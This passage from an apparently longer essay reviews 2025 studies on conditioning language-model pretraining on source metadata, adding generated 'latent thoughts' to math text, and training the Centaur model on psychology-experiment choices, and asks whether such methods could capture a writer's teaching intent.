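Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, changed this to

P(next token | source, text so far)

by putting the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page. The model is not trained to predict the name itself. For the last tenth of training, the researchers left the names out, so that the model would also work without them. The method resembles labeling robot trajectories as lessons or ordinary work, except that the web address comes free with the page.

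A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with the names averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to do as well, so the names reduced the data needed by a third. About half of the gain came from one test, OpenBookQA, and each result is from a single run. The method also helped, by varying amounts, with other text collections and with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

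The researchers could also use the names to partly control the finished model. On CommonsenseQA without worked examples, the model scored 54.7 percent. Putting the address of a trivia website before each question raised the score to 60.9 percent, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6 percent. The model's knowledge was the same each time, so the address must have changed which kind of writing it imitated.

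Gao and colleagues then replaced every website name with a meaningless code, using the same code for all pages from one site. The model did just as well, at 56.7 percent. Evidently the labels only had to show which pages belonged together, and didn't need a meaning the model had already learned. Short topic descriptions written by a language model worked almost as well.

This result suggests that just recording which texts came from the same source could help a model, even if nobody knows why the texts were written. If all the pages from one site are tutorials, the model can learn that from the pages. But the result gives no evidence that the pages' shared purpose is what helps. It could as easily be their topic, reliability or layout.

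Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) ran a more direct test in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with different labels before each page. One kind of label combined WebOrganizer's topic and format, so it could mark a page as a tutorial. This is close to telling the model what a text is for, but the average score stayed at 46.7 percent. Labels giving each page's educational score did not help either. Full web addresses raised the average to 47.8 percent, but only when the test questions came with worked examples. The researchers also could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' procedure, possibly because they used different data and tests.

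The topic and format labels did affect the finished model's behavior. Its average score rose from 46.7 to 47.5 percent when the researchers put a suitable label before the test questions. Labeling data by purpose might therefore add little to what a model learns but still help users request a particular style, including from a robot trained on mixed demonstrations.

How detailed the labels are also seems to matter. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, repeated the experiment with finer labels. Educational scores in tenths of a point raised the average to 47.3 percent, as did free-form descriptions of topic and format, while the coarse versions again made no difference. The coarse format label's earlier failure is therefore less surprising. All the pages in both studies had also passed an educational filter, which leaves less variation in purpose for a label to explain. Nobody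 seems to have tried a label for teaching intent on unfiltered web text, where it would have the best chance of helping.

### Reconstructing what the writer left unsaid

The other remedy is to guess what a writer left out and add it back. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text X as the result of hidden thoughts Z and train a model on both, so that it learns P(Z, X) instead of only P(X). Nobody recorded the thoughts, so the researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write plausible ones for every few sentences.

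One of their examples is a web tutorial on principal component analysis, a method for summarizing data. The tutorial's first step is to shift the data so that the average is zero. Although the page was clearly written to teach, it stresses that this step is necessary without properly explaining why. GPT-4o-mini adds the explanation that without the shift, the calculation would partly measure how far the data is from zero instead of how spread out it is.

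Ruan and colleagues tested the method by further training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. Most versions were limited to 480 million tokens of original text, and all had the same total amount of training. The table shows scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
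| Original pages, about 17 times as many and none repeated | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Rephrased pages | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Pages rephrased with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with separate thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Much of this improvement must come from GPT-4o-mini, which is better at mathematics than the small model and generated a large amount of new training material for it. The fourth row is the fairest comparison because GPT-4o-mini wrote out reasoning there too. Keeping the thoughts separate from the text added another 6 points on MATH and 12 on GSM8K. The model presumably benefits from learning what people write separately from what they think, since training on a mixture might lead it to predict explanations in ordinary pages.

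The researchers also let the small model write thoughts for itself, after some initial training on GPT-4o-mini's. For each passage, it wrote four candidates and chose among them at random, with probability proportional to

P(Z, X) / Q(Z | X)

where Q is the probability of writing that thought after seeing the passage. This favors thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easy to predict. A model trained on the chosen thoughts then wrote better ones for the next round, and its scores on MATH improved for three rounds. So the gains don't depend entirely on a stronger helper. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports that adding generated thoughts also works with up to 100 billion training tokens, particularly for tasks that require reasoning.

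The thoughts are useful guesses, and nobody checked them against what the writers were thinking. That hardly matters in mathematics, where a valid reason for a step is worth learning even if the writer didn't have it in mind, but it matters more for intent. For example, a helper that reads a mattress company's buying guide might supply the thoughts of a friendly expert when the writer was thinking about how to mention the spring sale. The method could include the writer's purpose among the thoughts, but these experiments did not test whether a model can infer that purpose correctly or would benefit from training on it.

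### Learning from choices instead of explanations

All these models learned from what people chose to write. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), also learned from records of what people did. The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model already trained on web text, and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Each transcript gives the participant's instructions, what she saw, and then what she chose. This further training scored the model only on predicting the choices.

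Centaur predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than the original Llama did. In nearly every experiment, it also did better than the models psychologists designed for that kind of task.

Such transcripts don't have the omissions found in captions and recipes, because the computer recorded every choice. A mistake that people make 30 percent of the time appears in 30 percent of the records, so the records are good data for predicting people but poor data for learning to do the tasks well. Researchers still decided which tasks to include, and most of Centaur's information about the world came from web text, so its success doesn't show that records of choices could replace explanations.

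The transcripts also include the instructions, which most robot datasets leave out. That would allow a test of teaching intent that none of these studies has run. Researchers could transcribe the tile game of Ho and colleagues in the same format, with each player's instruction to do the task or to show it, and train a model on some of the players. They could then change only the instruction and see whether the model's predicted revisits rise from around 0.10 per round toward 1.38. If they did, the same model could estimate the intent of a player whose instructions are unknown by computing

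P(moves | told to show) / P(moves | told to do)

This is the likelihood ratio from the lawn example, but the model would learn both probabilities from people's recorded behavior, so nobody would have to write a formula for how teachers behave. The model would still need what the player was trying to convey as an input, or it would have to average over the possibilities. It would also need training data from people known to be teaching.
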